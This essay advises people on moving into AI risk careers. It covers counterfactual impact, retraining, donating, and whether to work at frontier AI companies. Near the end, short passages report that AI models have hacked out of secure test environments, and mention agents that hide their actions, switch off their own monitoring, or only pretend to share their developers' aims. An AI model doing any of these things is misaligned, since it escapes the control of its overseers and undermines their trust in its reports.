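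Lawsen would apply the same rule to employers. He thinks they should try to hire the best person, even if that person already has an important job, and let the candidate decide. His manager, Michelle, was running a research institute when someone suggested she might like to try career advising.

He makes one exception, for someone with two offers that seem about equally good for them and for the world. They can ask both employers how close the next candidate was. One employer might say that three others were nearly as strong, and the other that it searched for nine months without finding anyone else who was good enough. Suppose Maya would add 10 units of value in either job, the next candidate for the first job would add 9 there or 4 elsewhere, and the second job would stay empty without her. The total is 10 + 4 = 14 if she takes the first job and 10 + 9 = 19 if she takes the second.

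### Do rival candidates still share the same aims?

All of this depends on Jonas doing something useful when he loses. In 2023, Lawsen was talking about applicants who mostly cared about the same things, though he didn't think they had to agree on much. For alignment research, he thought it was enough that they wanted AI to do what people intend.

There is some evidence that this was true of MATS fellows. In a 2024 survey, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes. Of these, 78% were working on alignment or related research, and 1.4% on making AI more capable. But only 46% of alumni replied, and people who had left the field had less reason to. The survey also covered only people who had won a place, unlike Jonas.

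Another survey comes closer to his situation. MATS asked fellows in summer 2023 what they might have done without the programme, and let them choose more than one answer. Half said they might have done independent research, 46% might have studied on their own and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Suppose a runner-up today is equally likely to do independent research worth 3 or to take a technology job worth nothing for AI risk. The average is 1.5, below the break-even point of 3, so the original Maya should now decline.

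But her alternative was worth 5, and few junior applicants have one that good. If she has no other offer, her alternative is probably worth about 1.5 as well. The total is then 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 if she accepts and 8 + 1.5 = 9.5 if she declines. In a crowded market, people with a single offer should take it without worrying about the runner-up. The worry makes sense mainly for people with a second strong offer, and those are the people Lawsen would tell to ask.

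The field has also grown and become better paid since 2023. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications rose to 2,210 in summer 2026, from 878 three cohorts earlier, and some of the newcomers may want a well-paid job in AI more than they want to prevent a catastrophe. In all three cohorts that MATS checked, mentors tended to give fellows with higher coding scores lower ratings for commitment to the mission. This is at most a hint, since, as with the basketball players, fellows with weak coding scores may have got in because they were unusually committed.

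The assumption is probably still safe for a research post at a small safety nonprofit, where the pay is modest and the application asks for essays about AI risk. It is much less safe for a security job at a large AI company. The runner-up there may be an excellent engineer who would otherwise protect a bank, which is useful but does almost nothing to reduce AI risk. This is close to the medical school case, so a security specialist who also has an offer from an organisation that has found nobody else should probably take that offer.

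## Underestimating how far an ordinary career can be redirected

The security specialist with two offers already has a skill that AI organisations want, but many people in ordinary careers assume they have none. An accountant or a hospital ward manager who starts to worry about AI at 38 may decide that the past fifteen years count for nothing, and that they must either go back to university to study machine learning or leave the problem to people who started earlier.

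People who assume they would have to start again to work on AI risk are treating three different moves as one. They could take a skill they already have to an organisation that works on AI risk. They could stay where they are and use the influence, contacts or money that their job brings. Or they could learn a new profession, such as AI research, which is the only one of the three that requires starting again.

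Suppose a finance director takes a finance job at a safety organisation and, after three months of settling in, is three times as productive as a junior would be. Over five years, the director would do 3 × 4.75 = 14.25 junior-years of finance work. If the director instead retrains for two years and then works as a junior researcher whose yearly output rises from 1 to 1.3 to 1.6, the total is 3.9 junior-years of research. Retraining is the better choice only if a junior-year of research is worth more than about 3.7 times as much as one of finance. With twenty useful years left instead of five, retraining would look much better, because the director would have time to become a senior researcher.

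### Taking a skill to a new employer

Many jobs at AI organisations consist mostly of tasks that people also do elsewhere. Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that anyone who has worked in business or almost any other field might have the skills for operations work, such as finding an office. Todd also called communications a huge bottleneck and said the field needs lawyers, historians, economists, and engineers who can help prevent pandemics.

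The think tank IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month policy fellowship, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. When it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship, it heard from only a few qualified people. An events manager with ten years' experience coordinating speakers could already do much of that job, but might never think of applying to an AI policy institute.

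How much of a person's experience carries over depends on their profession. A research institute would have little use for the ward manager's clinical skills, but it could use their experience with rotas, budgets and exhausted staff. A commercial lawyer knows how to find a clause in a draft AI law that a company could exploit, but would need to learn what AI companies do. A journalist can apply to the Tarbell Fellowship, which teaches the basics of AI reporting and pays fellows a stipend while they work in a newsroom.

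People who already work in government can move into AI risk work there more easily than outsiders can. According to a summary of national security careers on the page for 80,000 Hours' *Julian Gewirtz on the AI risks that actually scare Beijing*, relatively few people in that field understand the full range of risks from advanced AI. But entry is slow and much of the work is classified. A defence official who already has clearance could ask for a transfer this month, while an outsider might wait a long time to start.

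Successif, an organisation that helps mid-career and senior professionals move into AI risk work, reports that some of its clients keep the same job title, such as product manager or operations associate, and change only their employer. One client volunteered for four organisations, offering help with managing people and measuring impact. The commitments ranged from a single two-hour workshop to an hour a week for three months. None of the four had advertised for help, and an AI risk organisation eventually invited the client to join its advisory board. Even the three-month commitment, at about 13 hours in total, is a quick way to find out whether a skill is as useful in the new field as in the old one.

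### Three people who moved

Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy at Oxford and was most interested in philosophy of mind. Todd told 80,000 Hours that Whittlestone would have liked to continue as a philosopher but couldn't see how to have much impact that way. She looked into policy and nonprofits, then joined the Behavioural Insights Team, which works on evidence-based policy. She later moved into AI ethics and AI policy and became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *TIME* named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI.

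Whittlestone never started over. She used something from each job in the next, and she became fascinated by AI policy only after she started working on it. But Todd calls hers a "very old school example". She entered when the field was much smaller, and someone who took the same steps today would face far more competition.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, made a more recent mid-career move, going from entrepreneur to full-time student of AI about four years before interviewing Todd in May 2026. Labenz found 80,000 Hours' free advice useful, but didn't need a job at an AI safety organisation because the podcast became the job. Few people could support themselves that way at first, though an entrepreneur is better placed than most.

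*How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes an engineer who left a software job in 2023, at the end of their studies, expecting to need several years to build skills and connections. They volunteered at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, and about three months after leaving the job they were hired to organise a high-level international policy event. They had seen the advert but ignored it because it was for an intern with event-planning experience. CeSIA's director, who knew them from the volunteering, then asked if they were interested.

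The event went well, but the nine months of preparation were the hardest work the engineer had ever done, and they had little supervision. They wish they had made a fixed amount of weekly mentoring a condition of taking the job. By 2025 they were between jobs and looking for a new project. The move wasn't a failure, because they had become good at planning events and running a difficult project alone. But a person with two children and a mortgage might not be able to afford being between jobs.

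This engineer was just starting their career. People whose mid-career move went badly have little reason to publish an account of it, and employers and advisers have little reason to ask for one.

### Staying put and using the job

Some people can do more in their current job than in a new one. According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, OpenAI employees have raised concerns about the company's political activities, publicly and privately, and obtained clarifications and commitments. The page also suggests that lawyers, teachers and financial professionals who learn about AI risk now can have "tremendous influence" while their professions work out how to respond to AI.

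It is easier to believe that an OpenAI employee can influence AI through their job than that a typical teacher can. The claim is more convincing when someone can name a decision they could affect and the person who makes it. For example, an analyst at a pension fund could write questions for the fund's managers to ask an AI company about its safety testing. A parliamentary clerk could make sure a committee hears from a researcher before it votes on an AI bill. Someone who can't name any such decision probably has little influence over AI through their job, although that may change.

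Nearly anyone with a salary can donate. Todd finds it odd that many people who think AI is the most pressing problem work on AI but give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Todd says the value of extra money and extra people can differ between fields, but the difference would have to be extreme to justify working on one problem and funding another. A donor could reasonably prefer the more certain benefit of preventing malaria, but that is a different goal from reducing AI risk.

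Todd's example of what money could do is METR, a nonprofit that measures how close AI is to automating AI research. METR told Todd it had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. Even at two a quarter, finishing them would take nearly four years. Donations would help METR buy computing time and compete for technical staff, who could earn huge salaries at AI companies. However, even with more money, METR couldn't immediately get people to manage the new staff, and Todd said METR was far from the best place to donate.

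A rough calculation shows how donating compares with changing jobs. Suppose a safety organisation spends £150,000 a year on each researcher, including computing and overheads. Someone who earns £60,000 and gives away 10% pays for 4% of a researcher. If they could move to a job where they were half as useful as that researcher, they would do about twelve times as much good, before allowing for whoever else would have taken the job. A law firm partner who gives away £75,000 a year already pays for half a researcher, so the same move would do about as much good as the partner's donations.

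Todd also suggests explaining AI risk to other people and building political support for action on it. He thinks that if AI begins to improve itself, a pause of even a year or two would be very helpful, and that companies may not pause unless governments make them. He says that even correcting misconceptions on social media is useful and that anyone can do it, but he doesn't estimate how useful it is. A trade union official who gets AI safety onto the agenda of an annual conference probably achieves more than someone who argues with strangers online, because the members already trust the official.

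### Learning a new profession

Retraining is the right choice for some people, particularly those with a strong quantitative background who have tried research and liked it. *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019) describes several options for engineers who want to become research engineers on an AI safety team. They can apply for internships at safety organisations or, if they aren't ready for that, get an ordinary machine-learning job at a large company or a startup. If they can't get one, they can take a master's degree in machine learning, provided they can afford it. If none of this works, they can spend three months reproducing published papers and putting the code online.

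Many people would do these in the opposite order and begin by quitting to study alone. Carey thinks self-study can work for people who are exceptionally good at maths, but that it is riskier. Self-study is also less impressive than in 2019, because AI agents can now write much of the code for reproducing a paper.

The costs also support Carey's order. Suppose someone spends £2,500 a month. Three months of unpaid study would cost £7,500, and a one-year master's with a £20,000 fee would cost £50,000, before counting the salary they gave up. A machine-learning job would pay them while they learned. These figures are illustrative, and fees vary widely between universities and countries.

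The time a career change takes is harder to estimate. Todd's estimate of under a year applies to people with a quantitative background. For people who need to reskill, 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* suggests one to three years. A 45-year-old solicitor with no background in maths would probably need close to three years, and would then compete for junior posts with people half their age. The solicitor is right that becoming a researcher would mean starting again, but they could help with AI policy much sooner.

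### Todd's transition plan

In May 2026, Todd described to 80,000 Hours a "standard playbook" that people have used to change careers within months:

1. **Take a crash course.** Learn what the main problems are, when people expect advanced AI, what might help and which organisations matter. Todd recommends 80,000 Hours' reading list and an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety.
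2. **Choose a broad path.** This could be operations, communications, policy, technical research or a specialism such as law. Then list organisations that do this kind of work.
3. **Talk to as many people in the field as possible.** Ask how someone with your skills might help, and what you should do next to be in the best possible position for a particular job in three months.
4. **Apply widely.** Include fellowships, which may last three months, a year or even two years.
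5. **Do a portfolio project in any spare time.** This should be real work that an employer can look at, such as a piece of software or a series of articles.
6. **Reassess.** Take the best offer if there is one, and review the position after a year or two.

If there are no offers, Todd suggests spending one or two years learning a skill that will help with AI risk, wherever it can be learned well. That could be at a startup, in government or while working on a different cause. Todd would also consider contributing from an existing job. In the primer, 80,000 Hours argues that two years of excelling at something probably lead to more opportunities than four years of mediocre work on AI. This fallback suits people who expect to have time to use the skill. The shorter their timelines, the stronger the case for donating or using their present influence in the meantime.

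Experienced people should probably talk to a few people in the field before choosing a path, because they may not know which roles exist. A logistics manager, for example, may not know that research groups need people to run fellowships. They can also choose a project that shows their experience, such as a short guide to running a secure event, instead of a beginner's essay on AI alignment. Successif has seen clients spend too long on courses because studying feels safer than applying or contacting strangers.

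### Are 100 hours enough?

In 80,000 Hours' case for prioritising AI risks, Todd estimates that about 100 hours of reading and conversations can lead to a job. This estimate relies on the field being young and short of deep expertise. The primer gives a wider range of 20 to 200 hours and is mainly for people who are at least 25 and have some work experience.

The claim is plausible if the 100 hours come on top of a skill that employers already want. A lawyer who has worked 1,800 hours a year for ten years has 18,000 hours of legal experience. Another 100 hours would add less than 1% to that total, but the lawyer would spend them learning how to apply that experience to the new field. A new graduate who spends the same 100 hours will understand the field just as well but have much less to offer it.

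Todd's 100 hours also leave out most of the work of finding a job. One client of Successif talked to about 100 people before getting a suitable role through a referral. At an hour each, including preparation, those conversations would have taken all 100 hours, though other clients needed only a few conversations.

A more realistic plan might include 40 hours of reading, 30 one-hour conversations, 15 applications and a 75-hour project. If each application takes nine hours, roughly what the forum user yeedrag spent per fellowship application, the total is 280 hours. The reading and conversations take only 70 of those hours, so Todd may well be right about how quickly people can learn enough to be useful. But at ten hours a week, the whole plan takes about six and a half months.

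Todd's reason will also weaken over time. Only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, compared with over a thousand in 2025. Some of them now have the deep expertise that was missing, and a newcomer with 100 hours of reading has to compete with them for some jobs. Newcomers still have a good chance on questions that have only just come up, and in jobs where the employer lacks experience from outside AI.

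### What happened to everyone who tried?

Someone deciding whether to leave a job would like to know how many people like them succeeded. The published figures don't answer that question.

Successif bases its advice on more than 400 sessions with more than 200 professionals. It describes habits that helped "a majority of advisees in their transition success", but it doesn't report how many found a job, how long it took or what happened to the others. It also has no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many clients would have changed careers without its help. Its list of common obstacles is probably reliable, because advisers hear about them directly from clients.

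According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. That rate of about 14% isn't a reliable estimate of a nurse's chance of getting a job in the field after taking a course. Some participants were probably already on their way into AI safety, and others may have taken the course out of curiosity.

To estimate BlueDot's effect, 80,000 Hours assumes, rather than measures, that its courses made each of the 1,000 people around 10% more likely to join the field, which would be equivalent to nearly 100 extra careers. If that is right, about 13% of participants would have joined anyway, and the courses raised that by 1.3 percentage points, to a little over 14%. If joining would lead to ten years of useful work, that increase is worth about seven weeks of work per participant on average, which is a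 lot for a short course.

The 2024 survey of MATS alumni is better evidence. It found that 78% of respondents were doing alignment or related research. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, however, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing such research, to 90%, if all of them were. Either way, the survey is weak evidence about the prospects of someone MATS would reject.

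Success stories are even less informative. One person reports on the 80,000 Hours website that one of its advisers introduced them to the chief of staff at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, and that they had a job there within weeks. A single case can't establish how often introductions lead to jobs. Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific project, such as a course or fellowship, as one of the most important influences on their path. But the survey left out people who took the same courses and never found a job in the field.

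Stories also make successful moves look faster than they are. Suppose 100 people start looking for work in January. Ten find it within three months, fifteen more by the end of the year and another fifteen in the second year, while sixty never do. If an adviser asks in July how long it took, everyone who has succeeded by then will say under six months. The adviser could honestly report that successful people move quickly, even though most of those who will eventually succeed are still looking.

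A training organisation with more good applicants than places could learn much more about whether its training changes people's careers. It could choose among borderline applicants by lottery, then ask both those it admitted and those it turned away what they are doing two years later. Until someone does this, career changers can ask a programme's staff what happened to everyone who started in a particular year. If the staff don't know, career changers should plan for the move not working out, since it may well fail.

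### What a move can cost

Most of the opportunities to work on AI risk are in the US and UK, according to Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, because the largest AI companies and AI-focused nonprofits are there. Qualified people elsewhere may be unable to move. Someone in Nairobi or Warsaw may need remote work or an employer that can sponsor a visa, and a small nonprofit may never have sponsored one. Jobs in their own government or national media might be much easier to get.

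Family can limit a career change more than visas do. Successif's clients often worry about money, moving house and disrupting family life, and some feel guilty about leaving a team they have led for years. Many also have to get used to being beginners after years as experts, and a former department head may end up reporting to a 27-year-old.

80,000 Hours says that many organisations that recruit and train people for AI safety pay about as much as the private sector for similar work, though the median technical job pays more. Someone who would have to take a £20,000 pay cut could instead keep their old job and donate the £20,000. At the earlier figure of £150,000 for a researcher, that donation would fund about 13% of one. The person would therefore do more good in the new job if their work there is worth more than 13% of a researcher's, which is a low bar for someone who fits the job well.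 The decision often depends, though, on whether the household can live on the lower salary.

### Plan Z

In Super Data Science's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), Todd recommends having three kinds of plan. Plan A is a person's best guess at what to aim for, and Plan B consists of nearby alternatives. Plan Z is what they will do if everything goes wrong, such as returning to an old job or moving in with a friend.

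Writing down a Plan Z makes a vague fear specific. People sometimes find that the worst realistic outcome is less bad than they had imagined, or that they can improve it in advance. A nurse can keep their registration up to date, and a civil servant can ask for unpaid leave instead of resigning. If someone can't think of a tolerable Plan Z, Todd takes that as a sign to change Plan A to something that puts them in a better position to take risks later, such as spending a year saving.

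A Plan Z also needs a date or a bank balance that triggers it. Someone with £20,000 in savings who spends £2,500 a month can live for eight months without pay. If they would need about three months to find an ordinary job, plus a month for delays, they should start looking when they have £10,000 left, after only four months of trying to change careers.

Most people would do better to keep their job while they test a move. Someone who resigns could finish the 280 hours of preparation in about seven and a half weeks, but employers wouldn't reply any faster, so they might then wait months without a salary. Someone who can switch to a four-day week could put in 17.5 hours a week, counting evenings, and finish in 16 weeks, losing a little over three weeks' pay in total.

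Resigning first makes sense for people with plenty of savings and few dependants, or for those whose jobs leave them no energy in the evenings. CeSIA's director got in touch with the engineer who moved into policy partly because the engineer was available.

### Choosing between the three

80,000 Hours sorts visitors to its page by asking whether they work at a leading AI company, whether they hold a position of political or public influence, and whether they have skills or connections that could affect how people build or use AI. Almost any professional could answer yes to the last question, so narrower ones may help more:

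1. Can you name a decision about AI that you could influence from your present job in the next year, and the person who will make it? If so, stay for now and try to influence it.
2. Have you already been paid to do most of the tasks in a job that an AI risk organisation is advertising? If so, apply, and spend your 100 hours learning about the field instead of learning a new trade.
3. Could your household cope with the salary, the location and the chance that the job ends after a year? If not, look for remote or part-time work, or donate while you save.
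4. Is the work you want impossible to do with the skills you have, and has a short test shown that you're good at it and enjoy it? If so, consider retraining, and look first for an employer who will pay you while you learn.
5. If you've answered no to all of these, which skill that AI organisations need could you learn in the next one or two years, and who would be the best person to teach you?

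## Assuming that any job connected with AI reduces AI risk

Someone who knows what skill they have to offer still needs to check what an employer would use it for. People in a hurry often skip this check and apply for anything with "AI" in the title. They treat three descriptions of a job as if they were the same:

1. It involves working on AI.
2. The employer calls it safety work.
3. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

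A salesperson who persuades banks to buy chatbots works on AI, but not on safety. AI companies have many jobs like this. Denain and Hutcheson's *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026) found that openings in sales and similar "go-to-market" work were increasing fast.

An engineer on a company's safety team might spend a year stopping an AI shopping assistant from swearing at customers. The employer calls this safety work, but it does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Some safety work could even do harm. If engineers train a model to stop showing a worrying behaviour without removing the cause, the company may release it when it would otherwise have held it back.

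Meanwhile, a security engineer who stops thieves from copying a company's best model lowers the risk, even if the job advert never mentions safety.

### The dispute over frontier companies

The hardest jobs to judge are those at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. People who are equally worried about AI disagree about whether to take these jobs.

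80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives several reasons to join one. Safety researchers inside these companies have access to stronger models, more computing power and more information than researchers outside. Staff may also influence the company, and sometimes its competitors. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules for handling more dangerous models. This seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies within a year.

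The companies are also among the best places to learn about AI, and they pay very well. An engineer who earns £400,000 a year and donates £150,000 of it pays for one full-time safety researcher elsewhere, at the earlier figure of £150,000 a year per researcher.

The main reason not to join an AI company is that most staff speed up AI development, even if they never train a model. A recruiter or designer who makes the company more successful helps it build dangerous systems sooner, which leaves everyone else less time to prepare. Conscientious people who join may also make the company look more trustworthy than it is. A forum post, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, extends the case against joining to safety researchers, arguing that one more is unlikely to improve the odds much and that a contract may stop them from taking an important discovery elsewhere.

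Joining an AI company can also affect how employees judge it. Part of their pay is usually in shares, which they receive only if they stay. If shares worth £100,000 are due in two months, staying is worth £50,000 a month on top of salary. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

Turning down a harmful job can lead to a better outcome even if someone else then takes it, contrary to what some applicants argue. Suppose that Maya, from the earlier example, would do 10 units of harm in the job or 5 units of good elsewhere, while Jonas would do 8 units of harm in the job or have no net effect elsewhere. The total is −10 if Maya accepts the job and 5 − 8 = −3 if she declines and Jonas takes it. Being better at a harmful job than the runner-up is a reason to turn it down, because the better candidate would do more harm in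 it.

### How much one person speeds AI up

As a rough illustration with made-up numbers, suppose 30,000 people work on making AI more capable and 3,000 work on making it safe. If each year of work by the 30,000 brings advanced AI a year closer, one extra person of average ability brings it closer by 1/30,000 of a year, or about 18 minutes, for each year they work. Each of the 3,000 safety workers then has 18 minutes less to work before advanced AI arrives. Together they lose 3,000 / 30,000 = 0.1 of a year of one person's safety work, or about five weeks.

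On these numbers, an average engineer who pays for a full-time safety researcher does ten times as much good as harm. But a researcher who speeds AI up ten times as much as the average would cancel out the benefit of the same donation. The calculation leaves out the time that governments and the public lose, and the chance that competitors speed up in response. However, if progress depends mainly on computing power, an extra person brings advanced AI closer by less than 18 minutes.

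### Eleven anonymous answers

For 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, staff asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that make AI more capable. Eleven replied, some time before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Their views fall roughly into three groups:

| Broad view | Experts | What they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid it by default | 3, 5, 7, 9 | Private research by a team focused on alignment (3); companies that don't push the frontier or publish their methods (5); work with a big payoff of another kind (7); teams that really care about alignment (9) |
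| It depends on the work and the person | 1, 2, 4, 6, 11 | Junior jobs that teach a lot (1); safety research that is closely tied to capabilities (2); learning skills while staying in touch with people who worry about AI risk (4); student projects and most applied work (6); jobs that build trust between companies (11) |
| Usually acceptable | 8, 10 | A wide range of capabilities work (8); most engineering and research jobs, if the person could easily leave (10) |

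Much of the disagreement is about how much one person matters. Expert 8 pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would add only 1/6,000. Expert 9 replied, in effect, that a few top researchers account for much of the progress, and that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has double the impact, because they also slow AI down. In the calculation above, this choice gives an average person only 1.1 times the impact, and doubles it only for someone who would speed AI up ten times as much as the average. So Expert 8 could be right about most researchers and Expert 9 about a few top ones.

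The experts also disagree about the value of having more time before AGI. Expert 3 imagined a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or 10 years with one, in a world that survives for only five years after AGI. Half the problem could be solved in those five years, so the other half would need ten years of work before AGI. If AGI arrived in eight years, there would not be enough time. Expert 4 agreed that less time is bad for safety research, but noted that if AGI comes sooner, fewer companies will be in a position to build it. They thought the arguments on both sides were similarly strong and that nobody should be confident of the answer.

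Expert 5 attributed much of the harm to publishing methods that others can copy. Expert 11 cared most about whether the leading companies could trust each other. Expert 11 thought a capabilities job would probably be justified if the person could reduce by 1% one company's estimate of the chance that another will betray it, but perhaps not if the reduction were only 0.1%. Hardly anyone could tell whether they had achieved a 1% reduction or a 0.1% one. Expert 11 advised people who can't judge their effect on trust to avoid capabilities research.

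Experts who disagreed about capabilities work gave similar warnings about how a job changes people. Expert 1 noticed that people at these companies tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that this was partly due to wishful thinking and conformity. Expert 4 imagined someone who makes friends with AI researchers and ends up thinking the risk is overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Expert 10, who was among the most relaxed about capabilities work, still told people to avoid any financial or psychological situation that would make it hard to leave.

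### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours' answer on whether to work at frontier AI companies is "it's complicated". It recommends considering jobs there in safety research, security and some kinds of governance. It suggests avoiding most others, including sales, fundraising and making models more powerful, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to feel really good about helping the company succeed.

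It last revised this advice substantially in August 2024. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) announced the revision and explained that events over the previous year had made staff more concerned. OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who regained control after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety staff then resigned, and OpenAI dissolved their team.

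Part of 80,000 Hours' 2024 advice now looks dated. It thought work done after a model's main training was less likely to bring transformative AI closer. Since then, much of the progress in AI agents has come from reinforcement learning, which companies do at that later stage.

On a newer page, 80,000 Hours tells staff at frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon" and encourages them to use it. One of its examples is Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

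### People who joined, stayed and left

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith described leaving a funder of AI safety work to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks no private company should be able to impose that risk. He decided to accept shares for now, despite the conflict of interest, partly to donate and partly for his own security. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company.

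Others move between companies. According to VKTR, Dylan Scandinaro left safety research at Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness.

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

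Two researchers who stayed at Anthropic confirmed parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and wrote that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another team, wrote that the most senior staff are the most concerned. So an applicant can't assume that safety researchers who stay think the danger is small.

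The usual defence of staying is that less careful competitors don't want to slow down and would welcome a careful company dropping out. Zarkesh (2026) led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left after nearly two years. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh argues that this defence distorts people's judgement. If the case for racing depends on competitors being worse, staff have a reason to think badly of them, which makes it harder to agree to slow down together. Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its safety research and recent sacrifices, but is no longer confident that the company's existence makes the world better off.

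Zarkesh also admits not seeing the full extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving. This is useful evidence from someone who has both held such a job and left it. However, people who resign also have a decision to justify, and Zarkesh spent the three months after resigning talking to different people.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) isn't sure whether it is ever right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you would do it more safely. He argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Applicants can check whether a company is trying to change them by looking for actions that require sacrifice, which 80,000 Hours considers better evidence than statements. As recent examples, Zarkesh mentions Anthropic delaying its next major training run and OpenAI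 publishing closely guarded figures on how well its models predict text, which could help companies agree on a way to slow down.

### Learning in ordinary commercial AI first

Safety organisations can't mentor most of the juniors who apply, so some people advise juniors to start in less harmful commercial AI work, for example at a company that builds software for hospitals. 80,000 Hours includes such companies among its alternatives to frontier companies. Even Expert 5, who compared AI companies to people pulling an asteroid towards Earth for profit, thought it was acceptable to work at companies that don't push the frontier.

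The earlier calculation partly supports this advice. If a year of average capabilities work sets the safety field back about five weeks, a year spent building a tool on top of an existing model probably sets it back much less. The bigger loss is the junior's own time, which matters a lot for someone with an offer of mentored safety work but much less for someone who would otherwise study alone.

There are three main objections:

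- **AI may arrive too soon.** Some people who make this argument assume that dangerous AGI is at least six years away. On Clark's or Christiano's figures, a junior who spends three years learning may have little time left to use the skills.
- **The skills may not transfer.** A year spent on image models may teach little about language models beyond general programming. Commercial engineers can also usually see whether a change made the product better, so they get little practice at judging safety research, where success is often harder to see.
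- **People may not come back.** Expert 1 warned that promotions can keep people in capabilities work, just as they can in finance.

Someone in a junior role can reduce these problems by choosing work on language models, keeping in touch with people who work on AI risk, and setting a review date.

### Four questions about a job

Applicants can use the interview to find out what a job would really do:

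1. **What would change if the work succeeded?** The applicant should be able to finish the sentence "A catastrophe would be less likely because…" without using the word "safety".
2. **Who would use the result?** A warning that nobody has to read may change nothing.
3. **Would the work also make AI more capable or help the company sell more of it?** If so, the safety benefit has to be large enough to make up for it.
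4. **Could I leave?** This depends on savings, on when shares are due and on whether the applicant has friends outside the company.

An invented advert from a frontier AI company seeks an "agent safety engineer" who will "reduce unsafe actions and unnecessary refusals so that customers can deploy our agents with confidence". If the work succeeds, the product team will use it, customers will have fewer accidents and buy more agents, and the extra revenue will help pay for the next model. The job might still be worth taking if half of it were catching agents that hide what they are doing, so the applicant should ask how the last person in the job spent their time.

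The second advert, for an "infrastructure engineer" who will "maintain access controls on research computers", never mentions safety. If the work succeeds, it will be harder for thieves to steal models and for an AI agent to switch off its own monitoring. The danger from agents is realistic, since Marks pointed out that models from several developers have recently hacked their way out of secure test environments. The security team will use the controls every day, and the controls will do little to make AI more capable. This looks like the better job, unless the controls turn out to cover only office laptops.

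Both jobs probably pay partly in shares, so the fourth question matters equally for each. The applicant should also ask all four questions again if the job changes, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk to try out for other roles instead.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, people usually had to join a frontier AI company to get an employee's access to it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving similar access to a team from the nonprofit METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with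 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Jobs at outside evaluation organisations offer some of the access that attracts safety researchers to frontier companies, with less of the financial pressure. Evaluators answer to their own organisation and can publish their findings. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. They may still make friends at that company and start to share its views.

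Evaluators also have less power than their access suggests. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers know that evidence is missing. But evaluators can't stop a company from training a model. Their work lowers the risk only if the company, a government or the public acts on it, and a reassuring report might only help the company's reputation.

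Six places at one company are too few for most applicants, but the evaluators' own organisations also need people. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of AI can go wrong, including when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Someone could learn this at a frontier company, but 80,000 Hours warns that independent evaluators and governments may hesitate to hire people who still own shares in one. Anyone who plans to spend two years at a frontier company and then become an evaluator should find out before accepting the job when they could sell their shares.
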